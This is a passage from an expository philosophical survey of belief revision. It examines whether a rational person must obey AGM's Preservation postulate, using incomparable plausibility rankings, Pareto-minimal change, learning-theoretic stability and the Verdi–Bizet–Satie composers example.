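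Now she learns "not a", which is compatible with her beliefs because it is true in b, which she had left open. Of the remaining worlds, b and c, neither ranks above the other, so both are now best and she leaves both open. She no longer believes "not c", although what she learned didn't contradict it. Expansion would have left only b open.

She had ruled out c only because a ranked above it, so once the news eliminated a, she no longer had a reason to rule out c. She still satisfies Inclusion, but she believes less than Preservation requires.

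Benferhat et al. (2005), in *Revision of Partially Ordered Information*, argued that Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates suit only some of the cases in which worlds are incomparable, and proposed a different definition of faithfulness. Sérayet, Drap and Papini use this definition in *Encoding the Revision of Partially Preordered Information in Answer Set Programming*. It requires each ruled-out world to have *some* open world ranked above it. The ranking of a, b and c meets this condition because a ranks above c, but it fails the stricter condition that *every* open world must rank above c, because b doesn't. Under the weaker condition, c is ruled out at first because a ranks above it, but c may not stay ruled out after the person learns something that eliminates a.

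Making all worlds comparable doesn't solve the problem by itself. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, study rankings in which each world has an interval of plausibility instead of a single position. One world ranks strictly above another only if its whole interval is better, and worlds whose intervals overlap count as tied. Any two worlds are then comparable, but ties aren't transitive, because a wide interval can overlap two others that don't overlap each other.

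Their four-world example fits Nora's office when she has just seen the light. Lower numbers are more plausible.

| World | Who is in? | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | both | 1 to 1 |
| w2 | only Greta | 0 to 1 |
| w3 | only Hugo | 0 to 3 |
| w4 | nobody | 2 to 3 |

Worlds w1 and w2 rank strictly above w4, and every other pair is tied. No world ranks strictly above w1, w2 or w3, so Nora leaves those three open and believes that at least one of the two people is in. Then the colleague tells her that Greta is out, which leaves w3 and w4. Their intervals overlap, so she leaves both open and no longer believes that anybody is in. A systematic way of ranking worlds therefore produces the reaction that only Preservation excluded.

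Booth and Varzinczak note that also requiring every open world to rank strictly above every ruled-out world is enough to restore Vacuity. In Nora's case, w3 would have to rank strictly above w4. Ties among the ruled-out worlds could still be intransitive.

Falakh and colleagues also find that in some logics that lack the word "or", a revision can satisfy the AGM postulates even though no transitive ranking produces it. Their general theorem therefore uses rankings that compare every pair of worlds but aren't always transitive. The worlds that the person's beliefs leave open still have to rank best, so Vacuity still holds.

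### Incomparability without loss

Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991), in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*, drop comparability but keep Preservation. They allow two beliefs to be incomparable in entrenchment, perhaps because the beliefs concern unrelated subjects. A person is then neither more nor less ready to give up one than the other.

Lindström and Rabinowicz replace spheres with *fallbacks*, which are weaker sets of beliefs that a person can retreat to by giving up whatever isn't sufficiently entrenched. Spheres are nested, but two fallbacks can each leave open a world that the other rules out, so Lindström and Rabinowicz draw them as overlapping ellipses. To revise by p, the person retreats only as far as she has to. She chooses a fallback that is compatible with p, where no stronger fallback is compatible with p, and adds p to it. If several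 fallbacks qualify, as they may, several revisions are permissible.

Suppose that just before Hugo phones, Nora can't compare the plausibility of two explanations, that a colleague was misinformed and that someone forgot to turn off a light. One fallback leaves w2 and w3 open, and another leaves w3 and w4 open. When she learns that Hugo is out, the theory permits her to retreat to either one, so she may end up believing that only Greta is in or that nobody is.

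Every consistent fallback is a part of K, so it leaves open all the worlds that K leaves open. K is itself a fallback, so if p is compatible with K, then K is the strongest fallback compatible with p. The person doesn't need to retreat to a weaker fallback, and the only possible result is that she adds p to K and keeps everything she believed.

The ranking of a, b and c can't arise in Lindström and Rabinowicz's model, which allows incomparability only among worlds the person has already ruled out. If K leaves a and b open, every fallback that leaves c open must also leave b open. K leaves b open but rules out c, so b ranks above c, and c stays ruled out when the person learns "not a". A person can lose a belief on learning something compatible with her beliefs only if some world she leaves open doesn't rank above one she has ruled out.

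## Why would a rational person have to obey Preservation?

AGM's models guarantee Preservation, but that doesn't show that a rational person has to revise her beliefs as the models describe. By itself, Preservation is a condition that a change of belief either meets or fails. Anyone who calls a failure irrational has to say exactly what rationality requires and why.

### Four versions of the claim

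Lin distinguishes several ways to turn Preservation into a claim about rationality. They fall into four groups.

| Version | Claim | Open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each moment | A person is rational at a given time only if she doesn't violate Preservation at that time. | She may have to violate it to correct an earlier mistake. |
| Perfect rationality | A perfectly rational person has never violated Preservation and never would. | What follows for people who aren't perfectly rational? |
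| Strategy | A strategy for revising beliefs is rational only if every revision it allows obeys Preservation. | How does the rationality of a strategy bear on the rationality of the person who uses it? |
| Other things being equal | Other things being equal, a person shouldn't violate Preservation. | When are other things equal? |

The version of Preservation that applies at each moment fails in Lin's case of a person who remembers replacing a belief with its negation for no good reason. If she next learns something compatible with her current beliefs, this version forbids her to undo the mistake. Even a supporter of Preservation should want her to undo it, because she would still have the original belief if she had never violated Preservation.

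Lin considers limiting the rule to people who don't believe they have ever violated Preservation. This would excuse the person who is correcting a mistake, but most people would admit to having violated Preservation at some point, so the limited rule would constrain hardly anyone. A better exception would have to excuse that person without excusing nearly everyone else, and Lin expects it might need some complicated clauses.

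The case doesn't refute the other versions. On the perfect-rationality version, the person isn't perfectly rational, whatever she does next. On the strategy version, she was following an irrational strategy. A defender of the other-things-being-equal version can say that her earlier mistake makes other things unequal.

These versions also differ in what would refute them. One perfectly rational person who drops a belief on hearing compatible news would refute the perfect-rationality version, which most of the literature defends. The same person might not refute the other-things-being-equal version, but nobody can use that version to decide what to do in a particular case until somebody lists the things that have to be equal.

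### Keeping as much as possible

The usual argument for Preservation starts from the value of the beliefs a person already has. In 1988 Gärdenfors proposed a criterion of informational economy, under which she should give up as few of them as possible. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, finds the same idea in the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wanted a change of theory to disturb the existing system as little as possible. Gilbert Harman defended a similar conservatism in 1986. On this view, a person should give up a belief only when she has to. If new information is compatible with her beliefs, she can accept it without contradicting herself, so she doesn't have to give up anything.

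The argument depends on what "has to" means. If only a contradiction can force a person to give up a belief, Preservation follows at once, but then the premise is almost the same claim as the conclusion. A critic will say that a person also has to give up a belief when news takes away her reason for it without contradicting it. Quine's view doesn't rule this out. He wanted a theory to fit experience and be simple, as well as to disturb the old system as little as possible, so a simpler theory could be worth the loss of a belief that experience hadn't contradicted.

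Rott's main complaint is that AGM doesn't follow the principle of minimal change, which many of its supporters, including Rott, have cited as its rationale. If the news contradicts something a person believes, she can satisfy all eight postulates and end up believing only the news and its consequences, as happens with full meet contraction. Rott calls such a revision amnesic. It corresponds to a plausibility order in which all the worlds she had ruled out are equally plausible.

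Rott shows that AGM can't add a requirement to make the smallest change if change is measured in the most obvious way. Take any two different consistent belief sets, K₁ and K₂, that both contain the news p. Each differs from K on the sentences it has lost or gained. K₁ is closer to K than K₂ is if it differs from K on only some of the sentences on which K₂ differs, and on no others. When p contradicts K, neither set is ever closer than the other. Suppose K₂ contains a sentence q that K₁ lacks.

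1. K contains ¬p, so it also contains "¬p or q". K₂ contains this too, because it contains q. But K₁ contains p and not q, so it can't contain "¬p or q". K₁ has therefore lost a sentence that K₂ keeps.
2. K₂ contains "p and q". K doesn't, because it is consistent and contains ¬p. K₁ doesn't either, because it lacks q. K₂ has therefore gained a sentence that K₁ hasn't.

When Hugo phones, for example, Nora may leave open only w4, where nobody is in, or also w2, where Greta is in alone. If she leaves only w4 open, she keeps her belief that Hugo is in or Greta is out, but gains the belief that both are out. If she leaves both worlds open, she avoids the new belief but loses the old one. Neither result is closer to what she believed before.

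AGM also doesn't always follow the common slogan that a person should give up whichever beliefs are least entrenched. Suppose that before the call Nora ranks w3 (only Hugo is in) first, then w1 (both are in), then w4, and w2 last. Her belief that Greta is out is false in w1, while her belief that at least one of them is in is false only in w4. The second belief is more entrenched because w4 ranks below w1. Together the two beliefs imply that Hugo is in. When she learns that he isn't, w4 is the highest-ranked world left, so she keeps the belief that Greta is out and drops the more entrenched one.

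Rott argues only that conservatism doesn't explain AGM, not that it's wrong. He notes that only the two revision postulates about compatible news can be read as demanding minimal change. So a defender of Preservation can't present it as one application of a principle that runs through the theory. She has to explain why it's irrational to lose a single belief when the news is compatible with her beliefs, but permissible to lose nearly all of them when the news contradicts one.

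She could reply that the postulates are minimum requirements, and that compatible news is a special case because a person can accept it without losing any beliefs and remain consistent. That's true, but it doesn't show that maintaining consistency is the only good reason to give up a belief.

The way AGM constructs revisions gives little reason to obey Preservation. Partial meet contraction, in which a person keeps what the best remainders share, resembles sensible deliberation. But Lin points out that an argument from this construction must assume both that such a process is rational and that no rational process leads to a different result. Since the construction always obeys Preservation, anyone who doubts Preservation will doubt the second assumption. The first isn't obvious either. If "best" means best as a set of beliefs to retreat to, what several of the best remainders share may be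 worse than any of them, and it's unclear why a person should choose it.

### Losses and additions

In *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, Schulte (2001) works out what minimal change requires if gaining a belief counts as a change just as losing one does. He uses the Pareto principle from decision theory, which rejects an option if another is better in some respect and worse in none. A revision is Pareto-minimal if no other belief set containing the new information would let the person lose less without adding more, or add less without losing more. As before, losing or adding "less" means losing or adding only a proper part of the same beliefs, so Schulte doesn't need to weigh one belief against another.

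Schulte proves that a revision is Pareto-minimal exactly when it meets three conditions:

- K*p contains p. (This is Success, which he builds into the definition.)
- K*p ⊆ K+p. (This is Inclusion.)
- If p is already in K, then K*p = K.

Inclusion holds because a belief that doesn't follow from K and p is a needless addition. Suppose K*p contains such a belief, q. The person could instead keep only those members of K*p that also follow from K, p and ¬q together. She would then avoid believing q. She also wouldn't lose any more of her old beliefs, because everything in K follows from K, p and ¬q. The last condition holds because, if she already believes p, she can avoid all losses and additions by leaving K unchanged.

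These conditions give four of the five consequences of Vacuity. The one missing is Preservation. (Consistency and Extensionality don't follow either, but Schulte regards them as general principles of rationality, not as ways to keep changes small.)

In his example, a cognitive scientist believes that if SOAR, an AI system, isn't intelligent, then no machine is. She has no opinion about whether any machine is intelligent. Then she learns that SOAR isn't intelligent. If she keeps the conditional, she loses no beliefs but has to add the belief that no machine is intelligent. If she drops it, she loses a belief but can go on suspending judgment about machines in general. The first option loses less and the second adds less, so both are Pareto-minimal, but Preservation allows only the first.

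Nora has the same choice when she hears that Greta is out. She can conclude that Hugo is in, or she can stop believing that anybody is in. Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, concludes that a person who learns p, and did not already believe it, can discard everything except p and its consequences and still make a Pareto-minimal change. AGM permits this loss only when the news contradicts her beliefs, but it is Pareto-minimal even when the news is compatible with them.

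Deriving Preservation requires the further assumption that avoiding losses always takes priority over avoiding additions. A person who follows this priority first keeps all her beliefs, then adds as little as she can. Schulte proves that she will always end up with K+p. AGM requires this result when p is compatible with K, but when p contradicts K, K+p is inconsistent. If she insists on consistency and still puts avoiding losses first, she ends up with an opinion on every question, as Alchourrón and Makinson had found in 1982. AGM therefore doesn't apply this priority when p contradicts K.

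There is some reason to treat news that fits a person's beliefs differently from news that contradicts them. Most of her new opinions would be arbitrary if the news contradicted her beliefs, but if it fits, everything she adds follows from the news and what she already believed. That helps only if her old beliefs still deserve her trust after the news. The cognitive scientist may well have good reason to believe the conditional now and less reason to believe it once she hears about SOAR, but Preservation would still require her to keep believing it.

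Schulte suggests that the priority suits some beliefs better than others. A theory may record reliable observations, and then a person has good reason to hold on to it. Or it may be her best current conjecture, in which case the reason is weaker. (Two other defenses, one that treats beliefs as certainties and Hannes Leitgeb's appeal to stably high probability, depend on how belief is related to probability.)

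However, Schulte also finds that the Pareto principle does support Preservation if we count only changes to a person's belief base, which contains her basic beliefs but not the beliefs she merely infers from them. Suppose the scientist's conditional is one of her basic beliefs. When she adds that SOAR isn't intelligent, her conclusion about machines in general doesn't count as a change, because she only infers it. Dropping the conditional would change her base without avoiding any other change, so she should keep the conditional. In general, a Pareto-minimal revision of a belief base by news compatible with it adds the news and removes nothing.

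Schulte imagines a physicist who accepts a differential equation for some system. The equation fits many possible histories, but once she measures the system's starting state, it may commit her to a prediction for every later time. Schulte thinks it is defensible to count this as adding a single belief or as adding a great many. But if she wants to avoid error, she can't ignore the predictions, because she may now be wrong about every one of them if the equation is wrong.

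### Finding the truth

William James gave would-be knowers two commandments, which Rott quotes: "We must know the truth; and we must avoid error". Preservation helps a person follow the first, because if the news is true and compatible with her beliefs, she keeps every true belief she had.

She can't expect to keep all her true beliefs when she learns a truth, p, that contradicts what she believes. Rott shows that she always loses at least one, unless she comes to believe every truth at once. Let r be a truth that she doesn't end up believing. She used to believe "¬p or r", because it follows from ¬p, which she believed. It is also true, because r is true. But she can't still believe it, because together with p it implies r.

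But a person who obeys Preservation also keeps every false belief that the news doesn't contradict, and she may infer new ones from it. Suppose somebody left the office light on and nobody is in. Because of the light, Nora falsely believes that at least one of Greta and Hugo is in. When she learns that Greta is out, Preservation leads her to believe, also falsely, that Hugo is in. If she had instead stopped taking the light as a sign that someone was in, she would have given up the first false belief and avoided the second. But if Hugo had been in, she would have missed a truth. The aims of believing truths and avoiding errors don't settle which reaction is better in a single case, so it makes sense to ask how a policy does over a whole inquiry.

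Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, found it astounding that nobody had asked whether the proposed rules of belief revision are good for finding the truth. Formal learning theory gives a way to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes it as a mathematical theory of how to get from observations to correct and informative conclusions. A problem consists of a question, the possibilities that are open at the start, and the observations a person might make. Her strategy solves the problem if, in every possibility, she eventually reaches a point after which she always believes the true answer, even if she doesn't know she has reached it. Learning theory therefore evaluates whole strategies, so any support it gives Preservation is for the strategy version.

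A person can obey Preservation at every step and still never find the truth. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem with three possibilities that fits Nora's office. Suppose Nora knows that Greta, Hugo or both are in, and she listens at the door. She will eventually hear anyone who is there, and will keep hearing them from time to time, but she never gets direct evidence that someone is absent. She considers "only Greta" and "only Hugo" equally plausible, and "both" less plausible than either.

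Nora uses minimal revision, which changes the plausibility order as little as possible. It moves the most plausible worlds where the news is true to the top and keeps the rest in the same order.

1. Nora hears Greta. The most plausible world that fits is "only Greta", so she believes that Greta is alone.
2. She hears Hugo. "Only Hugo" still ranks above "both", so she now believes that Hugo is alone, although she has just heard Greta.
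3. She hears Greta again and switches back.

If both of them are in, she will go on like this forever, yet each of her revisions satisfies all the AGM postulates. Conditioning, which also satisfies the postulates here, permanently discards any world where the news is false. If she had used it, hearing Greta would have eliminated "only Hugo", hearing Hugo would have eliminated "only Greta", and she would have been left with the truth.

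If Nora instead ranked all three worlds equally at the start, she would remember both voices and conclude that both people are in. But if only Greta were in, Nora would hear her over and over and never conclude that Hugo was out. Kelly proved in 1999 that people who use strict forms of minimal change can't both remember the past and predict the future. He called this limitation inductive amnesia.

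Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision can still solve any problem with finitely many possibilities if, for everything a person might observe, she might also observe that it's false. Minimal revision would work for Nora if she could open the door and see an empty chair.

Obeying Preservation, then, isn't enough for finding the truth. To see whether violating it makes the truth harder to find, consider a problem that Lin works through. A scientist observes ravens one at a time and wants to know whether all ravens are black. Lin compares three policies:

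- The skeptic believes only what her observations entail. However many black ravens she sees, she never concludes that all ravens are black.
- The inductivist starts out the same way, but after 100 black ravens and no others she believes that all ravens are black. She gives this up if she sees one that isn't.
- The counter-inductivist believes after 50 black ravens that *not* all ravens are black. After 100 she changes her mind and believes that they all are.

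| Policy | Finds the truth if all ravens are black? | Finds the truth if some aren't? | Can give up a true answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | no | yes | no |
| Inductivist | yes | yes | no |
| Counter-inductivist | yes | yes | yes |

(The table assumes that if some ravens aren't black, the scientist eventually sees one.)

If raven 101 is white, the counter-inductivist gives up a true answer, because after 50 ravens she believed that not all ravens are black and after 100 she stopped believing it. Lin calls a policy stable if a person who follows it never gives up the true answer once she has it. Only the inductivist's policy finds the truth and is stable in every possibility. One might therefore argue that hers is the only rational policy of the three, on the principle that if some policy for a problem can meet a standard, a rational policy for that problem must meet it too.

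Of the three policies as described, however, AGM allows only the skeptic's. The inductivist violates Inclusion at the hundredth raven, because "all ravens are black" doesn't follow from a hundred black ravens. The counter-inductivist violates Preservation there, because one more black raven doesn't contradict "not all ravens are black".

AGM does allow an inductivist who believes that all ravens are black before she has seen any, and she does as well as Lin's inductivist. But as Lin notes, AGM also allows counter-induction. Suppose a person at first expects one of the first hundred ravens not to be black, and considers "all ravens are black" the next most plausible possibility. If the first hundred ravens are all black, the hundredth contradicts her expectation, so Preservation doesn't apply, and she switches to believing that all ravens are black. If the next raven is white, she has given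 up a true answer, just as Lin's counter-inductivist did.

Stability does, however, support part of Preservation. Suppose a person believes an answer to her question and then drops it, although everything she has observed is still compatible with it. Then there is a possibility in which that answer is true and she makes exactly those observations. In that possibility, she stops believing a true answer, which stability forbids. So if her policy is stable in every possibility, she never drops an answer before her observations refute it.

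This argument has two limits. The first is that it applies only where stability is possible, and for some questions it isn't. Suppose a scientist knows that at most two ravens are white and asks whether the number of white ravens is even or odd. To be sure of finding the truth, she must eventually say "even" if she keeps seeing only black ravens, "odd" if she then sees one white raven and no more, and "even" again if she sees a second. So if there are two white ravens, she may have to give up the true answer, "even", and return to it later, whatever policy she uses to find the truth.

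The argument also covers only complete answers to the question. When Nora sees the light and asks who is in, her belief that at least one of them is in rules out one of the four possible answers and leaves the other three open. She has no complete answer yet, so if she drops that belief when she hears that Greta is out, she isn't giving up a true one.

Learning theorists measure minimal change by how often a person changes her mind over the whole inquiry, while AGM's supporters measure it by how much she gives up in a single revision. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) states the learning theorists' version as a norm: a person should believe something only as part of a method that minimizes how many times she will have to change her mind.

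Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, study a particular kind of wasted change, the cycle. A person goes through a cycle if she moves from one opinion to another that contradicts it, perhaps through several more, and ends up with an opinion that implies the first. They compare two rules, both applied to her opinion about the question she is investigating:

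- No retraction without refutation: if her opinion is compatible with the new information, she keeps it. This is Preservation applied to the question.
- No reversal without refutation: if her opinion is compatible with the new information, she doesn't adopt one that contradicts it. She may still suspend judgment.

Genin and Kelly prove that if a policy solves a problem and never leads to inconsistent opinions, it avoids cycles exactly when it obeys the *second* rule. The counter-inductivist is an example of how a reversal leads to a cycle. At the hundredth raven she abandons "not all ravens are black" for its opposite, although her first opinion may still be true. If it is, she will have to return to it, because her policy always leads to the truth in the end. Conversely, anyone who goes through a cycle returns to an opinion that implies her first one. If she is consistent, her observations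 can't have refuted that first opinion, so she reversed it without refutation.

They also prove that a policy that solves a problem without cycles follows a version of Ockham's razor. A person who follows such a policy believes an answer only if further observations would eventually refute it if it were false. After seeing only black ravens, she may believe that all ravens are black, since one white raven would refute that, but she must not believe that some aren't, since no number of black ravens could refute it.

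The first rule implies the second, but a person can avoid cycles without following the first. Suppose Nora thinks that at least one of Greta and Hugo is in. She then hears that Greta is out, and now thinks that either Hugo is in alone or nobody is in. Hugo being in alone is possible under both opinions, so she hasn't reversed anything, and she can still find out about Hugo without her opinions forming a cycle.

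## Can possibilities that cannot be ranked produce counterexamples?

If a person revises her beliefs by ranking worlds, she can violate Preservation only when some world she leaves open doesn't rank above one she has ruled out. A story about three composers may describe a rational person in that position.

Suppose Nora believes that Verdi is Italian, that Bizet is French and that Satie is French. Then she learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. At least one of her first two beliefs is false, and she can't tell which, so she gives up both. The news has nothing to do with Satie, so she goes on believing that he is French.

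Next she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. She had left open that Verdi is French, so this is compatible with what she believes. It now follows that all three men come from the same country, though she started out thinking that one was Italian and two were French. If she suspends judgment about which country it is, she stops believing that Satie is French. Preservation requires her to keep that belief and conclude that all three are French.

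Lin presents the story as a possible counterexample to the claim that a perfectly rational person never violates Preservation, because nothing in it seems to make Nora irrational.

### From Quine to Stalnaker

The composers come from a puzzle about counterfactuals, which are conditionals about how things would have been. Shaffer (2016), in *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, traces it to two sentences that Quine published in 1950. According to the first, Bizet would have been Italian if he and Verdi had come from the same country. According to the second, Verdi would have been French. The two sentences seem equally good, but they can't both be right, because the men would then have swapped nationalities and still not been compatriots.

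Stalnaker and Lewis both held that such a sentence is about the worlds most similar to ours among those where its "if" clause is true. A world where both men are Italian seems no more similar to ours than one where both are French. Lewis counted both sentences as false. Stalnaker assumed a single most similar world, and since nothing settles which one it is, he counted each sentence as neither true nor false.

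Ginsberg (1984) repeated the puzzle for readers in artificial intelligence in *Counterfactuals*, a report on how programs could use counterfactuals for tasks such as finding the faulty part in a circuit. According to Lin, the version with Satie that philosophers now discuss is adapted from Stalnaker, who varied an example Ginsberg published in 1986. Quine and Ginsberg had asked what would have been the case, whereas Stalnaker (1994), in *What is a Nonmonotonic Consequence Relation?*, asked what a person should believe.

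Whether the two possibilities tie or cannot be compared makes little difference to Quine's sentences, but it determines whether Nora can lose her belief about Satie.

### Eight worlds

If each composer is either Italian or French, there are eight worlds. Each is named by three letters giving the nationalities of Verdi, Bizet and Satie in that order, so IFF is the world where Verdi is Italian and the other two are French. Lin ranks the worlds by the mistakes Nora would have made at the start. One world ranks above another if, in the lower world, she would be wrong about every composer she would be wrong about in the higher one, and at least one more.

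| World | Whom was Nora wrong about? | After the first discovery | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | nobody | eliminated | eliminated |
| FFF | Verdi | open | open |
| IIF | Bizet | open | eliminated |
| IFI | Satie | eliminated | eliminated |
| FIF | Verdi and Bizet | eliminated | eliminated |
| FFI | Verdi and Satie | ruled out, below FFF | eliminated |
| III | Bizet and Satie | ruled out, below IIF | open |
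| FII | all three | eliminated | eliminated |

(Here "eliminated" means that the news is false in that world. "Ruled out" means that the news is true there but a better world is available.)

At the start, IFF ranks above every other world, so Nora holds all three of her original beliefs. The first discovery leaves four worlds. FFF ranks above FFI because FFI adds a mistake about Satie, and IIF ranks above III for the same reason. FFF and IIF involve mistakes about different people, so neither ranks above the other. Nora leaves both open, and Satie is French in both.

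The second discovery leaves FFF and III. In FFF she was wrong about Verdi, and in III she was wrong about Bizet and Satie. Neither set of mistakes contains the other, so the two worlds are incomparable and she leaves both open. Satie is Italian in III, so she no longer believes that he is French.

She had ruled out III only because IIF was better, and the second discovery eliminated IIF. This matches the abstract ranking of a, b and c, where IIF is a, FFF is b and III is c.

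### Rational monotony

Stalnaker argued against rational monotony rather than Preservation. Rational monotony is the counterpart of subexpansion in nonmonotonic logic, where adding premises can defeat a conclusion. For example, "Tweety is a bird" supports "Tweety flies" until we add the premise "Tweety is a penguin".

The notation p ⇝ r means that r is a reasonable conclusion from p. In 1991 Makinson and Gärdenfors proposed reading this as a claim about belief revision. On their reading, p ⇝ r holds exactly when Nora, given her present beliefs K, would believe r on learning p, or in symbols, r ∈ K\*p. Each rule about reasonable conclusions then becomes a rule about revision.

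| Rule | As a rule about conclusions | As a rule about revision |
|---|---|---|
| Monotony | if p ⇝ r, then p ∧ q ⇝ r | K\*p ⊆ K\*(p ∧ q) |
| Rational monotony | the same, unless p ⇝ ¬q | if ¬q ∉ K\*p, then K\*p ⊆ K\*(p ∧ q) |
| Cautious monotony | the same, provided that p ⇝ q | if q ∈ K\*p, then K\*p ⊆ K\*(p ∧ q) |

The first rule does not hold in nonmonotonic logic. Under rational monotony, an extra premise can defeat a conclusion only if the original premise supported the negation of that extra premise. *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* argues that any reasonable system of inference should meet this condition.

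Strasser and Antonelli (2024) set out the objection step by step in *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*. Let p be "Verdi and Bizet are compatriots", q "Verdi and Satie are compatriots" and r "Satie is French".

1. On learning p, Nora would still believe r, so p ⇝ r.
2. Before learning p she would have rejected q, because she thought Verdi was Italian and Satie French. On learning p she would no longer have an opinion about Verdi, so she would no longer reject q.
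3. Rational monotony therefore requires p ∧ q ⇝ r. But on learning that all three are compatriots, she would suspend judgment about r.

Freund and Lehmann (1994) prove in *Belief revision and rational inference* that if a revision satisfies all eight AGM postulates, the corresponding relation ⇝ obeys rational monotony. Their proof doesn't use Inclusion or the half of Vacuity that contains Preservation. Those postulates relate K\*p to K, whereas ⇝ only records what Nora would believe after learning something. So Preservation follows from rational monotony only if we also assume that learning a tautology leaves K unchanged.

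Lin points out that Stalnaker's version also differs from the story of Nora's two discoveries. Stalnaker compares two things she might learn from the same starting point, p alone or p and q together. The two facts together contradict her original beliefs, so Preservation doesn't apply. Lin has her learn them one after the other, and Preservation applies to the second.

Someone could therefore accept Stalnaker's judgment and still obey Preservation. On this view, Nora would have no opinion about which country the composers came from if she heard both facts at once, but would conclude that they were all French if she heard the facts a day apart. The six basic postulates permit this combination, but it's hard to see why a delay should settle Satie's nationality when she ends up with the same information either way. Anyone who agrees with Stalnaker about hearing the facts together therefore has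 a good reason to agree with Lin about hearing them separately.

The composers case is not a counterexample to cautious monotony, a weaker rule that applies only if Nora would already believe q on learning p. After the first discovery, anything she believes is true in both FFF and IIF, so learning it eliminates neither. FFI and III still have a better world above them, so she keeps all her beliefs. The same reasoning works for any transitive ranking of finitely many worlds, even if some can't be compared. Lin uses the composers ranking to prove that a system with cautious monotony in place of AGM's stronger postulates doesn't imply Preservation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* describes rational monotony as the more controversial of the two rules.

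### Counting mistakes

Goodman and Salow reject Preservation on other grounds but doubt that this case refutes it. They retell it with three friends, each of whom speaks one language. On Monday Anna believes, on little information, that Giuseppe speaks Italian and that Georges and Erik speak French. On Tuesday she learns that Giuseppe and Georges speak the same language, perhaps by seeing them talk. On Wednesday she learns that Giuseppe and Erik do too. Should she still believe on Wednesday that Erik speaks French?

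She should keep her belief if she ranks worlds by *how many* mistakes she made on Monday. Any two worlds are then comparable, because any two numbers are. In the composers' notation, FFF and IIF involve one mistake each, while FFI and III involve two. After the first discovery, she leaves FFF and IIF open, as before. After the second, FFF involves fewer mistakes than III, so she keeps her belief and concludes that everyone speaks French.

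Counting mistakes treats them all as equally serious, which may seem arbitrary, but the argument does not depend on this assumption. After the first discovery, Nora suspends judgment between FFF and IIF, so if all worlds are comparable, these two tie. IIF ranks above III because III adds a mistake about Satie. By transitivity, FFF also ranks above III. So if Nora's opinions about Verdi and Bizet carry equal weight, giving any weight to her opinion about Satie is enough to rank FFF above III.

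The answer is the same if we use probabilities. Suppose that each of Nora's three original opinions has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. Then FFF starts with a probability of 8.1% and III with 0.9%. After both discoveries, only these two worlds are left, and FFF is nine times as probable as III. Her confidence that Satie is French is therefore 90%, the same as at the beginning. Her opinions about Verdi and Bizet favor different countries and cancel out, so her confidence depends only on her original opinion about Satie.

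A critic of Preservation has to deny that FFF and IIF tie. If they did tie, making one of them slightly worse would break the tie. III is just IIF with an extra mistake, so if FFF still isn't better than III, the relation between FFF and IIF must be something other than equality. That could be right if Nora has no idea how reliable her opinions are. But then the critic has to explain why being wrong about two composers isn't even slightly less plausible than being wrong about one, and the story gives no reason. (Goodman and Salow do think there is a powerful argument against comparability, though not a conclusive one, which comes from the need to avoid skepticism about knowledge.)

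### Losing the belief either way

Goodman and Salow credit Ginger Schultheis with a further objection to Lin's ranking. Suppose that after the first discovery Nora instead learns that Verdi and Satie are *not* compatriots. That leaves IIF, where she was wrong about Bizet, and FFI, where she was wrong about Verdi and Satie. These are also incomparable, so she leaves both open. Satie is Italian in FFI, so she again drops her belief that he is French.

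So she believes that Satie is French, but she would stop believing it if she asked whether Verdi and Satie were compatriots, whatever the answer was. She can work this out before she asks, so it is unclear why she believes it now.

Goodman and Salow turn the objection into the principle that if a person believes something, and exactly one of a finite list of discoveries must be true, then she could make at least one of those discoveries and keep the belief. They prove that this principle holds whenever all worlds are comparable and new evidence doesn't change the ranking. It can fail if some worlds are incomparable.

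In probability theory, Nora's present confidence that Satie is French is an average of the confidence she would have after "yes" and after "no", weighted by how likely each answer is, so it can't go down in both cases. A defender of Lin's ranking must therefore say that her belief doesn't reflect such a degree of confidence. That is coherent, but it makes her belief look more like a result of not having asked than a settled view about Satie.

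The objection applies to only one way of violating Preservation. A person who would drop a belief after learning one answer but keep it after learning the other satisfies the principle.

### What exactly did Nora learn?

One can also defend Preservation by arguing that the story misdescribes the news. Some alleged counterexamples do disappear when the news is described more carefully. Lin discusses one from Katsuno and Mendelzon, in which Nora believes that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. Someone tells her that a book *has just been put* on the table. She now believes that there is a book there, but has no opinion about the magazine, so she seems to have given up "not both" after hearing news compatible with her beliefs.

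In fact she hasn't given up any belief. She believed that exactly one of the two was on the table at noon, and she still does. The news concerns 12:01, and her earlier beliefs don't imply that the magazine was absent then. AGM describes how beliefs about a fixed world change, so if the world itself changes, the beliefs must specify the times they are about.

The composer example is harder to deal with in this way. Lin suggests that a defender of Preservation might deny that a person simply receives the information "Verdi and Satie are compatriots". On this view, Nora receives the information that her music teacher said so, or that a chart shows both men in the same color. The defender would then have to show that no careful retelling of the example violates Preservation.

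Redescription alone doesn't achieve this. If Nora had no opinion about what her teacher would say, then "My teacher said that Verdi and Satie are compatriots" is compatible with her beliefs, and Preservation still requires her to go on believing that Satie is French. Redescription helps only if it adds some detail, such as that Nora previously believed her teacher would never say this. Also, in Goodman and Salow's version, Anna may see for herself that two people are speaking the same language.

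The most developed dispute about what counts as news concerns a case Stalnaker published in 2009. Someone has flipped two fair coins in separate rooms. Alice reports that the first landed heads, and Bert reports that the second did. Then two witnesses who are more reliable, Carla and Dora, speak at the same moment. Carla reports that the first coin landed tails, and Dora reports that the second did. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports that the first landed heads. What should someone who has heard all these reports believe about the second coin?

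Presumably she should believe Dora, since Elmer said nothing about that coin. But a postulate that Darwiche and Pearl proposed for repeated revision requires her to disregard a piece of news entirely if the next piece contradicts it. If Carla's and Dora's reports count as one piece of news, Elmer's report cancels both, and she goes back to believing Bert.

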